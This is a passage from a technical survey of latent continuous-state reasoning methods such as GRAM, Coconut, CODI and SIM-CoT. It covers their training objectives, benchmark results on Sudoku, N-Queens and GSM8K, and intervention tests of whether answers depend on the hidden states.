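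These vectors are probably not reasoning in the sense of steps between a question and an answer, because they describe a whole text at once and the prior never learns to produce them from a question. Kong and colleagues treat the Gaussian prior as a starting point and suggest replacing it with a learned model that generates a chain of latent thought vectors, which might represent logical deduction.

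### GRAM: random steps towards a puzzle's solution

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a model that learns a chain of continuous states through a lower bound. GRAM solves puzzles and doesn't process language. It has about 10 million parameters and trains on pairs of a puzzle and its solution. Like its deterministic predecessors HRM and TRM and looped language models, it repeatedly applies one small network to an internal state.

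GRAM's state has a fast part and a slow part. In each transition, the network refines the fast part four times (six for Sudoku) and then proposes a new slow part, $u_t$. GRAM adds random noise to this proposal:

$$h_t=u_t+\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(u_t),\,\sigma^2(u_t)\big)$$

The noise can have a nonzero mean, so it can push the state in a learned direction as well as spread it out. After three transitions, a decoder turns the slow part into a complete solution. The model runs 16 such rounds, each starting from the state where the last one stopped, for 48 transitions in total.

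Two small networks produce the mean and standard deviation of the noise. The prior network receives only $u_t$, which depends on the puzzle and the noise so far. The posterior network also receives the solution $y$. During training the noise comes from the posterior, and in use it comes from the prior. The bound for the whole trajectory is

$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y\mid h_{48})\big]-\sum_{t=1}^{48}\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\epsilon_t\mid u_t,y)\,\|\,p(\epsilon_t\mid u_t)\big)\Big]$$

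This is a true evidence lower bound because the model draws its noise from the same two distributions that appear in each KL term.

Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagation through all 48 transitions. To save memory, Baek and colleagues apply a loss at the end of each round and send gradients only through that round's last transition. As a result, only 16 of the 48 KL terms enter the loss. In the other 32 transitions, no KL term directly penalizes the posterior for using the solution. The 16 penalties still restrain it there indirectly, because the same posterior network serves every transition.

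Baek and colleagues therefore call their objective a biased surrogate for the bound. They also multiply the KL term by a weight between 0.015 and 0.5, depending on the task, which is another reason the objective may not be a lower bound. To check whether training on the surrogate still improves the bound, they computed the full bound on validation puzzles throughout training. It improved steadily along with the surrogate on both tasks they checked, Sudoku and an eight-queens puzzle. This doesn't show whether exact gradients would have led to a better model.

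The main tasks were Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles with few clues, and N-Queens. In N-Queens, the model receives a chessboard with some queens placed and must add the rest so that no two attack each other. The boards with ten queens have 2.93 valid completions on average. All values in the table are percentages. Accuracy with 20 samples is measured on a single answer chosen from the 20, and GRAM chooses it by majority vote. The last column is the share of all valid completions that appear among 20 samples.

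| Model | Sudoku, 1 sample | Sudoku, 20 samples | 10 queens, 1 sample | 10 queens, 20 samples | Completions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 56.8 | same | 37.8 | same | 4.7 |
| TRM | 83.6 | same | 17.5 | same | 2.0 |
| Autoregressive Transformer | – | – | 90.0 | 95.1 | 53.2 |
| GRAM | 86.6 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 57.5 |

On ARC-AGI-1, which tests abstract visual patterns, GRAM scored 50.3% and TRM 44.6%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, GRAM scored 9.5% and TRM 7.8%, a difference smaller than GRAM's variation between training runs.

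In a further experiment, Baek and colleagues froze everything except the prior network and trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a valid board. Accuracy with one sample on the ten-queens task rose from 89.7% to 99.1%. Evidently the rest of the model could already solve nearly all of these boards, and the prior was the weak part because training it to imitate the posterior, which has the solution, had not been enough.

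### Latent Imagination Thinking

*Latent Imagination Thinking* (Farid, Bratulić and colleagues, on the ICLR 2026 programme) also trains on Sudoku, both as text and as images of handwritten digits. The posterior is a teacher that refines its internal state using extra information about the task, and the prior is a student that learns to predict these refinements without that information. The training term, which the paper calls an imagination loss, has a stop-gradient on its targets, as in FLAIR.

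The visual model solved nearly all the puzzles in the visual baseline and produced varied solutions. Adding the same loss to the best existing text-based model improved its accuracy by 14.8%. Even the text version is a puzzle solver, since its "language" consists of Sudoku symbols.

### A language model with a random memory

*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (Haq, 2026) adds a small state to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and leaves the original weights frozen. After each question and answer, a recurrent network updates the state, which then adjusts the language model's computation through a low-rank change to its weights. The input no longer includes the earlier text, so any information the model uses from earlier exchanges must come from the state.

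The outcomes are the answers. The prior for the next state depends on the current state and the exchange just completed. The posterior may also use the answer that the new state is supposed to predict. Haq derives the evidence lower bound for the whole sequence of states, with one reconstruction term and one KL term per exchange.

The experiments with random states use a different objective. They draw four states, called particles, from the prior and average the probabilities they give to each observed answer. Each particle's weight depends on how well it predicted the earlier answers. The log-probability of the answers under this average is close in form to the multi-sample bound with no separate posterior. Haq adds a loss that pulls the model's final prediction towards the exact Bayesian posterior over the possible answers, so the main results depend on more than outcome data. This exact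 posterior is available because the task is synthetic.

In this task, the secret code is one of four numbers. The model receives three yes-or-no answers about it, each correct with probability 0.8, and must state how likely each code is. Even a model that reasons perfectly would identify the code only 55.5% of the time, so the model should be judged on whether its stated probabilities are right.

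### ReGuLaR: a lower bound on written reasoning

A model trained with a variational objective may still need reasoning annotations. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on questions, worked solutions and answers, and its lower bound is on the probability of the words in the worked solutions.

ReGuLaR divides a solution into segments, usually sentences, and trains a language model to replace each segment with one Gaussian state. The model samples the states in order, each from the question and the earlier states. It must predict the words of each segment from that segment's state, and the answer from all the states together. A KL term keeps each state near a target made from the same segment. To make the target, a program renders the segment as an image, a frozen image encoder converts the image into a vector, and a small trainable network maps the vector to the mean of a Gaussian.

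The paper calls the distribution from which the model samples its states the posterior and the target made from the worked solution the prior, the reverse of this report's usage. In the derivation, the target for predicting a word may depend only on the segment's earlier words, but in training it depends on the whole segment, including the word to be predicted. This takes less compute and is more stable, but it removes the guarantee of a lower bound.

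With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ReGuLaR solved 34.9% of the problems in a version of GSM8K, using an average of 3.7 states per problem. CoLaR, which compresses groups of written tokens into states, solved 26.6% with 5.6 states, and Coconut solved 20.5% with six. Once trained, ReGuLaR needs only the question, but its training uses worked solutions to provide both the words to reconstruct and the targets for the states. Without those solutions, only the loss on the answer would remain.

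*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) needs no lower bound to train its distribution over states, because a normalizing flow is an invertible network whose probability density can be calculated exactly. The method also needs annotations, though, because the states it learns to generate come from an encoder applied to written solutions.

### What sampling several trajectories gained

On Sudoku, a single GRAM trajectory scored only about 3 points higher than TRM's deterministic one. That gap is based on three training runs per model, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.3 points, and GRAM has somewhat more parameters. Sampling twenty trajectories and taking a vote added another 9.5 points. TRM can use similar computation to run a longer trajectory, and it reached 92.1% with 320 rounds, compared with GRAM's 96.1%. GRAM took 0.18 seconds per puzzle and TRM took 2.8, because separate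 trajectories can run at the same time.

Much of this gain doesn't require a learned distribution, though. When Baek and colleagues started TRM from 20 random states and took a vote, it reached 91.2%. GRAM scored 96.0% when the noise had a mean of zero and so could only spread the states out. A Sudoku puzzle has one solution, so correct trajectories agree while wrong ones tend to differ, and almost any source of variety makes voting useful. On ARC-AGI-1, extra trajectories added nothing to voting over 50 transformed copies of each puzzle.

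The learned direction matters when a puzzle has several solutions. On the eight-queens task, GRAM scored 100% with 20 samples. It scored 62.1% with zero-mean noise, and TRM with random starts scored 71.4%. GRAM's decoder fills in every square at once. If two completions are equally good, a deterministic model learns to give each one half the probability on the squares where they differ, so its final board may mix queens from both. Random noise lets GRAM settle on one completion before the decoder runs.

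A language model can also settle such choices as it writes. The autoregressive Transformer in the table writes the board one square at a time, so each queen it places affects where it puts the next. With one sample it did as well as GRAM on ten queens (90.0% against 89.7%), although GRAM was better with 20 samples and found slightly more completions. Ordinary text generation already provides most of the benefit of random hidden states, so they can add less to a language model than to a puzzle solver.

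In Haq's experiment, random states improved the model's probabilities but not its choice of answer. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.009 nats with four particles and 0.042 with a deterministic state, compared with 0.411 for a uniform guess. The deterministic model identified the secret code slightly more often (55.4% against 53.9%), which Haq attributes to how the models break ties. Each of the four particles came to represent one of the four codes. The model responded to new evidence by updating the particles' weights and hardly moved the particles themselves.

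This arrangement suits a task with as many particles as there are possible answers. In a separate preliminary study, Haq trained the particle model without the exact posterior. On four codes, its divergence was 0.197 nats, compared with 0.469 for a uniform guess. Adding the exact posterior to the training reduced the divergence to 0.108 nats. With eight codes and four particles, the model trained without the exact posterior had a divergence only 44% lower than that of a uniform guess.

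### Evidence about collapse

The clearest comparison comes from Kong and colleagues, whose model collapsed when they replaced the inner optimisation with an ordinary encoder. This is consistent with He and colleagues' explanation that collapse happens when the posterior lags behind the model, since fitting the posterior separately to each text leaves little chance for such a lag.

Baek and colleagues guard against collapse with KL balancing, which gives 0.8 of the KL term's weight to moving the prior towards the posterior and 0.2 to moving the posterior towards the prior. FLAIR in effect uses weights of 1 and 0. The best evidence that GRAM uses its noise is an experiment in which it generated Sudoku boards from a blank grid. A model that ignored the noise would produce the same board every time. GRAM produced 100,000 boards, of which 99.05% were valid, and no two valid boards were the same.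 It had trained on 50,000 solutions, so at least 49,050 of the valid boards were not copies of training examples.

Some variants of GRAM failed in a way that looks more like answer leakage. When Baek and colleagues kept the learned mean of the noise but removed its randomness, accuracy fell to zero on both Sudoku and eight queens. Leakage is a likelier reason than their explanation, a lack of exploration, because TRM doesn't explore either and solves most of the Sudoku puzzles. Without noise, the posterior can encode the solution precisely in the state, so the decoder may learn to rely on information that is missing when the model is used. Accuracy also fell to zero on eight queens when the posterior added noise at each of the four refinements of the fast part, which Baek and colleagues attribute to the extra information about the solution that reaches the state.

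Haq tested dependence on the state directly, mainly in deterministic models. In a version of the code task with reliable clues, resetting the state before the final question reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 24.6%, about chance, and substituting the state from another episode had the same effect. In a preliminary experiment on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, resetting the state raised the average loss from 0.642 to 1.016 nats, but using the state from the wrong passage raised it by only 0.002. The model therefore needed a state to answer well, but the state contained almost nothing specific to the passage.

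## Comparisons of answer-only training with step supervision

GRAM learned useful states from puzzles and their solutions alone. Language models with continuous states have mostly been trained with help from written reasoning steps, and several studies vary the amount of help. Most use GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 385,000 word problems that GPT-4 generated from GSM8K, with the steps reduced to bare equations. In one problem, 30% of a company's 600 employees get a promotion, 10% get a bonus, and the question is how many get neither. The steps are 600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240 and 600−240=360. Answer-only training would use only the final answer, 360.

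### Coconut

Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), begins with ordinary training on written solutions. It then replaces the written steps with continuous states, one more step at each stage, starting from the front. If $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the annotated steps and $z_j$ is the state (or states) replacing step $j$, the loss at stage $k$ is

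$$\mathcal L_k=-\log p(s_{k+1},\dots,s_K,y\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

In the first stage of the example, the model no longer writes 600×30/100=180, but it still has to write 180+60=240 two equations later. A state that stores 180 makes this easier, although no term in the loss directly requires the state to do so. In the last stage only the answer remains, so the loss is the same as in answer-only training, but the model has already learned from annotations at every earlier stage.

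Hao and colleagues tested how much this history matters by removing parts of the method. They used GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that require finding a path through statements such as "every X is a Y". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only, no hidden reasoning | 16.5 | 76.7 |
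| Answers only, with continuous states | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Coconut's stages, but no states | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |

Without the stages, the states did not help on either task. On ProsQA, the stages alone produced nearly all of the gain, so gradually removing the written steps seems to have taught the model to answer directly. On GSM8K, the states added 12.5 points over the stages alone.

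### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replace the stages with distillation inside a single model that learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write the annotated steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous states and then the answer. A third loss term pulls the student's internal vectors towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:":

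$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}}+\mathcal L_{\text{student}}+\frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\mathrm{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}]-h^l_{\text{student}}\big|$$

Here $h^l$ is the vector at layer $l$, $M$ is the number of layers and sg is the stop-gradient, as in FLAIR. The states have no labels. The annotations influence them through the weights shared with the teacher and through this one position, which comes after the last state.

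With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.1% for written steps and 19.1% for direct answers. Without the distillation term it solved 24.5%, although the same model was still learning to write the steps in its other task. Learning to reason in words did not by itself carry over to the hidden states. The last step of each annotated solution also had to be removed. In the example, that step contains 360, which the teacher could copy to the colon without summarising the earlier steps. When Shen and colleagues kept the last step, accuracy fell to 31.7%.

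Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, reimplemented CODI with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 85% of the training data. The reimplementation scored 49.7% to 51.4%, compared with 57.1% for written steps and 26.5% for direct answers. They report that training often diverged and had to be restarted from an earlier checkpoint, but they give no figures and cannot rule out a difference from the original code.

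*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* describes both methods as using written steps indirectly. Later research also relies on written steps. For instance, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a causal study of both methods, first trains its GSM8K Coconut models on written solutions.

### SIM-CoT

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, give each state its own target. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives only the state $z_k$ and has to write step $s_k$. The loss is

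$$\mathcal L=-\lambda_{\text{step}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_{\text{dec}}(s_k\mid z_k)-\lambda_{\text{ans}}\log p(y\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_K)$$

Teacher forcing supplies the earlier tokens of each step and of the answer. The gradient of the first term passes through the decoder into the states, so the first state in the example must contain enough information to reconstruct 600×30/100=180. The decoder is not needed after training.

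This form of step supervision was designed to stop Coconut from collapsing. When the number of hidden steps increased from four to five, GPT-2's accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The hidden states had become nearly identical, and projecting them onto the vocabulary gave mostly numbers and hardly any operators. Such a model might retain 600 and 30 but not the operation needed to multiply them. With step targets, training remained stable at eight hidden steps.

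On GPT-2, the targets raised Coconut's GSM8K accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, but CODI's only from 42.0% to 42.6%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they raised CODI's accuracy from 61.1% to 64.1%. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) trains Coconut on logic questions with a similar target for each replaced step. From the fourth stage on, the model with these targets had higher accuracy and faithfulness scores at every checkpoint than the model without them.

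### Shortcuts under weak and strong supervision

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* classifies Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT (added to CODI) and CoLaR as strongly supervised. CoLaR trains each state to match the average of the vectors for several written tokens, five in this comparison. All the methods compared use annotations beyond the answers, so even the weakly supervised ones are not trained from answers alone.

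One experiment set the number of states to zero after training. On ProsQA, accuracy barely changed for any method except CoLaR, which fell to about 50%, the chance level. On GSM8K, the Llama version of CODI still solved about 30% of the problems. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a shortcut, but Shen and colleagues got 30.9% from a Llama model of the same size trained to answer directly. Without its states, CODI may be solving only the problems that need no steps, in which case the states account for nearly all of its gain over direct answering.

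Another experiment added random noise more than a hundred times the size of a typical state. The table shows accuracy before and after, in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 100.0 → 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 98.2 → 60.9 |
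| Written steps | 61.7 → 0.0 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 90.6 → 0.4 |

With Llama on GSM8K, the weakly supervised methods kept about half of their accuracy, while the strongly supervised methods kept less than a fifth. This pattern did not hold with GPT-2, where Coconut kept a smaller share than either strongly supervised method. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT's accuracy hardly depended on its states, so giving each state a target does not guarantee that the model uses the states. CoLaR did depend on its states, but its 25.2% accuracy on GSM8K is below what Llama can achieve by answering directly.

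The near-zero scores for written steps are hard to interpret. The noise affected only the token just before the answer, and a model that had lost its reasoning could still guess half of the ProsQA answers correctly. A score of 0.4% therefore suggests that the noise disrupted the output itself. If a model stays accurate despite the noise, it can answer without the altered state, but a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that the model was reasoning with that state.

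The study also made Coconut depend on its states on ProsQA by changing the training in two ways. It mixed examples from earlier stages into later ones and, early in training, applied the loss only to the next step instead of everything up to the answer. With both changes, GPT-2 scored 93.6% normally and 4.4% with noise. With either change alone, it still scored about 94% with noise. Standard Coconut includes the answer in its loss at every stage, so the model gets a lot of practice going directly from question to answer.

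### Whether the states explore several paths

Hao and colleagues compare continuous reasoning to a breadth-first search, which examines every option at one depth before going deeper. In one ProsQA example, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one concept after the first state. After the second state, it gave 0.87 to a concept that follows from a different first step.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* tested this on GSM8K with GPT-2, using a version of Coconut that mixes examples from different stages. The mixing alone raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. The model took its first few steps in continuous states, then sampled the remaining steps in words 100 times. For comparison, a model wrote the same number of initial steps in words, choosing the most likely tokens, and then sampled the rest.

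After one continuous step, the 100 attempts gave 28 different final answers on average, compared with 9 after one written step. At least one attempt was correct on 82% of problems with the continuous step and 62% with the written step. But the most common answer was correct about equally often, on 44.2% of problems with the continuous step and 44.1% with the written one. After five steps, it was correct less often with continuous steps (39.4%) than with written ones (43.6%).

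The study rejects breadth-first search partly because the number of possibilities did not keep growing with depth. That test seems too strict, because a successful search ends with one answer. The majority votes are better evidence against it, since a search should concentrate probability on the correct path. Some of the variety may come from states that have lost information, which leaves the model to guess.

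The study also proposes a trade-off in which stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but leaves less room for alternatives. The evidence that it leaves less room comes mostly from CoLaR on GPT-2, which averaged 3.2 different answers, while the other methods averaged 13 to 16. SIM-CoT averaged slightly more than CODI on both models, as did CoLaR on Llama.

### Information about the answer and about the steps

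*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* explains the failure of answer-only states through mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Answer-only training increases the information that the states provide about the answer, $I(z;y)$. For the states to be meaningful steps, each should also be informative about its own step:

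$$I(z_t;s_t)=H(s_t)-H(s_t\mid z_t)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. Increasing $I(z;y)$ does not ensure this. In the example, a first state that encodes 360 identifies the answer perfectly but gives little help in recovering 600×30/100=180. The conditional uncertainty is intractable, but the average loss of any decoder $q$ that reconstructs the step from the state is at least as large, so

$$I(z_t;s_t)\ \ge\ H(s_t)+\mathbb E\big[\log q(s_t\mid z_t)\big]$$

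SIM-CoT's step loss therefore raises a lower bound on this information. In practice, the argument concerns what a decoder can extract from the states. The states are deterministic functions of the question, so a state that merely copied the question would contain everything the question implies about the steps, even though the model had not worked out any of them.

The study distinguishes two forms of guidance. Trajectory supervision trains the states so far to predict the remaining written steps, as Coconut does. Space supervision trains each state either to let a decoder reconstruct its step or to lie close to the average embedding of that step's tokens. The table shows GPT-2's best accuracy on GSM8K-Aug for each combination.

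| Target for each state's content | Answer only | With trajectory supervision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 31.2 |
| Average embedding of the step | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| Decoder reconstructs the step | 18.2 | 34.9 |

GPT-2 scored 18.7% with no hidden reasoning and 43.1% with written steps. Hidden states trained only on answers did not improve on the 18.7% baseline, and one version scored only 9.8%. Adding the states in stages without written steps also gave at most 18.7%, so the gradual schedule did not help without the step annotations. Adding a decoder target had no benefit without trajectory supervision. According to the study, the states learned to meet the decoder target while the model still reached its answer by another route.

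Matching average embeddings hurt results in both columns. An average discards word order, so 12−3 and 3−12 have the same target. Even when the program supplied the exact averages, accuracy peaked at 41.2%.

During answer-only training, the first state received most of the gradient and the later ones received little. Shen and colleagues had worried that the first state would learn poorly because it is furthest from the answer. Validation loss fell early and then rose, and the states drifted away from the region where embeddings of written steps lie.

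The result also held for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 33.8% with answer-only states, 33.0% with direct answers and 60.2% with written steps. On ProntoQA, a simpler set of logic questions, GPT-2 scored 78.6% with or without answer-only states and 97.4% with trajectory supervision.

All the GPT-2 models in the main comparison started from a checkpoint trained on written solutions for 11 epochs. If anything, that should have helped the hidden states trained only on answers, so their failure is convincing evidence against this method at this scale. The result doesn't extend to written traces, where VeriFree and JEPO improved accuracy from answers alone. A pretrained model can already write some useful traces, and training makes them more common, but pretraining included no comparable training in reasoning with its own vectors.

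To measure what the states contained, the study trained a single decoder to reconstruct the annotated steps from every model's frozen states. It concludes that the recoverable information strictly limits accuracy, but its results do not fully fit that conclusion. With a small Transformer as the decoder, trajectory supervision plus average embeddings had the worst reconstruction loss (1.10) but was more accurate (23.2%) than every answer-only version. Answer-only training with a decoder target had nearly the same loss as trajectory supervision alone (0.78 against 0.72) but was 13 points less accurate.

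*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes when outcomes alone can force information about steps into a model's reasoning. Let $r$ be the model's representation before it reasons, $d$ the outcome it must predict and $s$ the correctness of each step. The argument amounts to

$$I(z;s\mid r)\ \ge\ H(d\mid r)-H(d\mid z,r)-H(d\mid s,r)$$

The reasoning must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to predict beforehand, the reasoning determines the outcome, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. A shortcut makes the outcome easy to predict beforehand, so the lower bound on this information is small. Even without a shortcut, a right-or-wrong outcome has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the bound guarantees at most one bit about the steps. The reasoning could satisfy the bound by indicating that some step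 is wrong without identifying which one.

### Could an answer-conditioned posterior replace the annotations?

Neither the weak-versus-strong comparison nor the information-theoretic study tested an answer-conditioned posterior. Such a posterior could solve part of the problem by giving every state its own target, as FLAIR's helper does. The training signal then wouldn't have to travel back from the answer through all the later states. But without annotations, nothing would prevent the posterior from leaking the answer, 360, into every state.

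Decoder targets are a further reason for caution, because they came from correct written solutions and still didn't help under answer-only training. The comparison is imperfect because a posterior can supply states that make the answer easier to predict from early in training, so training rewards the model for using them.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a student model can learn bad habits from written traces produced with the answer in view. The student tended to state its answer early in its own solutions, even though it no longer had the answer. On 387 problems that all three models in the comparison solved, the gap in this tendency was 9.4 points. Zhou et al. and Wen et al. had better results with hinted traces, but their methods favour traces that the model could plausibly have written without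 the hint. ReGuLaR's lower bound does not avoid the problem, because it also needs annotations.

### Are annotated steps the right target?

An annotation explains a solution in words, which may not match the computation a network must perform. For example, training Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden states to encode carried digits would have taught it the method of addition it described instead of the one it used. Hao and colleagues similarly note that Coconut's loss allows hidden states to represent a step more effectively than the words they replace.

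CODI's states give some support to this view. When Shen and colleagues projected them onto the vocabulary, they found intermediate results separated by seemingly meaningless states, perhaps because each calculation takes more than one pass. A rule of one state per equation would not allow these extra states. In the information-theoretic study, allowing two states per step raised the best result from 34.9% to 39.1%.

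*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues that matching states to steps one by one is too rigid. Its method lets a state correspond to parts of several steps and lets several states share one step. The method also favours keeping the original order, but gradually weakens this preference during training. On GSM8K-Aug, it beat SIM-CoT by 2.3 points with GPT-2 and 4.6 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.5 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

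Ning and colleagues suspected that CODI's distillation transfers unnecessary processing involved in reading and writing words, which they associated with a model's first and last layers. They therefore matched only the middle ten of Llama's 16 layers, and accuracy fell. All of these attempts still train on written solutions, so they support using annotations more loosely rather than abandoning them.

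The same objection applies to measuring meaning by how well a decoder recovers the annotated steps. A model could solve the employee problem by subtracting 30% and 10% from 100% and taking 60% of 600. It would reach 360 validly without computing 180 or 240, so the decoder would recover little of the annotated solution.

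## Intervention tests: does the answer depend on the hidden reasoning?

The question influences both the hidden reasoning and the answer, so the two can match even when the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Higher accuracy is also weak evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning, because the improvement may come from the training that accompanied it. An intervention keeps the question and the trained model fixed, changes the reasoning and measures the effect on the answer. If the answer changes, neither the shared question nor the training can explain the change.

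The original and inert versions of the two-trace model have the same likelihood but respond differently to an intervention. Replacing trace A with trace B raises the reference answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in the original model and leaves it at 0.18 in the inert one.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which correlation was misleading in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, the logic task on which Hao and colleagues had compared continuous reasoning to a breadth-first search. With each state, the model gave more probability to concepts on the way to the correct answer, as one would expect from a search. But a control model that used learned placeholder tokens, and never fed its own states back, showed the same pattern. Removing Coconut's states lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%.

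### Four interventions and their confounds

The simplest test removes the hidden reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. If the model rarely trained on questions without hidden reasoning after them, accuracy may drop only because the format is unfamiliar. Unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous, because networks often have several ways to compute the same output. Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may use its hidden reasoning when it has it and compute the answer another way when it doesn't.

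Swapping replaces the model's hidden reasoning on one question with its hidden reasoning on another. The model really produces these states, so only their pairing with the question is unfamiliar. The test is most informative when the two questions have different answers, because the researcher can check whether the model switches to the other question's answer. But even a swap can disrupt a model. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tested 64 pairs of inputs in a two-layer model, combining the hidden states from one input with the tokens of the other. In one version of the model, 47 outputs matched the hidden states, 16 matched the tokens, and one matched neither.

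A targeted edit changes one part of the reasoning, such as the 13 in the triangle problem, so that the researcher can predict the new answer. With continuous states, the researcher moves a state in a chosen direction. Almost any input to a neural network has some direction in which a small change affects the output, so a successful edit shows that a state can influence the answer, but not that it normally does. The minimum control is a random edit of the same size.

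Adding noise to a state or overwriting it with zeros requires no theory of what the state contains, but it can create a state that the model would never encounter in use. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compared six such operations on CODI, including zeros, average states and several kinds of noise. Weaker operations changed fewer answers, but sensitivity varied from step to step in much the same way under all six, so the pattern is not specific to zeros. The paper acknowledges that strong interventions may still take the model outside its normal range.

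Removal and swapping can give opposite results on the same model. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that learned to reason from images of written solutions. RoT uses continuous states, and DLR-SFT uses codes from a fixed list. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Change to the hidden reasoning | RoT | DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Taken from another question | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
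| The same for every question | 0.43 | about 0.53 |
| Random, of the usual size | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Removed | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The swaps show that RoT needs plausible states in the hidden-state positions, but that it matters little which question they came from. Without the swaps, the removal test would suggest that RoT reasons with its states. DLR-SFT's answers do not depend on its codes at all, and its accuracy fell to 0.01 when Wei and colleagues hid the question from the answering step. They attribute these results to training in which the model has access to the question when it answers. One part of the loss shapes the states and another rewards the answer, but neither requires the answer to depend on the content of the states.

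### Removing states from Coconut and CODI

Four studies apply these tests to Coconut or CODI. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, train four Coconut models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five states each. The other three studies test both methods with six states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Aswal and colleagues use GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

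The table shows Aswal and colleagues' accuracy with the states and after removing them, in per cent.

| Training | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
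| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |

The states are nearly irrelevant on ProsQA but matter a lot on GSM8K for most models. Some of the drop on GSM8K, though, probably occurs because removing the states disrupts the model. Without its states, the GPT-2 Coconut model solves 7.7% of the problems, less than half of the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from GPT-2 trained to answer directly.

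With GPT-2, the mixed-stage version of Coconut scored higher on GSM8K without its states than with them. This is probably because its training examples from other stages included some with no states and all the steps written out. Removing the states may have prompted the model to write out its steps, which would mean the test replaced hidden reasoning with written reasoning. Its score without the states, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written steps.

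*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* overwrote one state at a time with zeros and let the model recompute the later ones. In several models, this changed about 10–20% of answers or more on GSM8K, depending on the step. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger models were less sensitive than weaker ones. In written solutions, the effect of changing one step passed mainly to the next step, while in continuous reasoning it often skipped to later steps.

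When Chang and colleagues removed all six states, only 10.7% of answers changed. Keeping the first state reduced this to 8.7%. This difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for their description of early states as causal hubs.

### Swapping and editing states

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ProntoQA and then swapped hidden reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did the same with written traces. All figures in the table are percentages.

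| Model | Written trace: accuracy | Answers changed | Continuous states: accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
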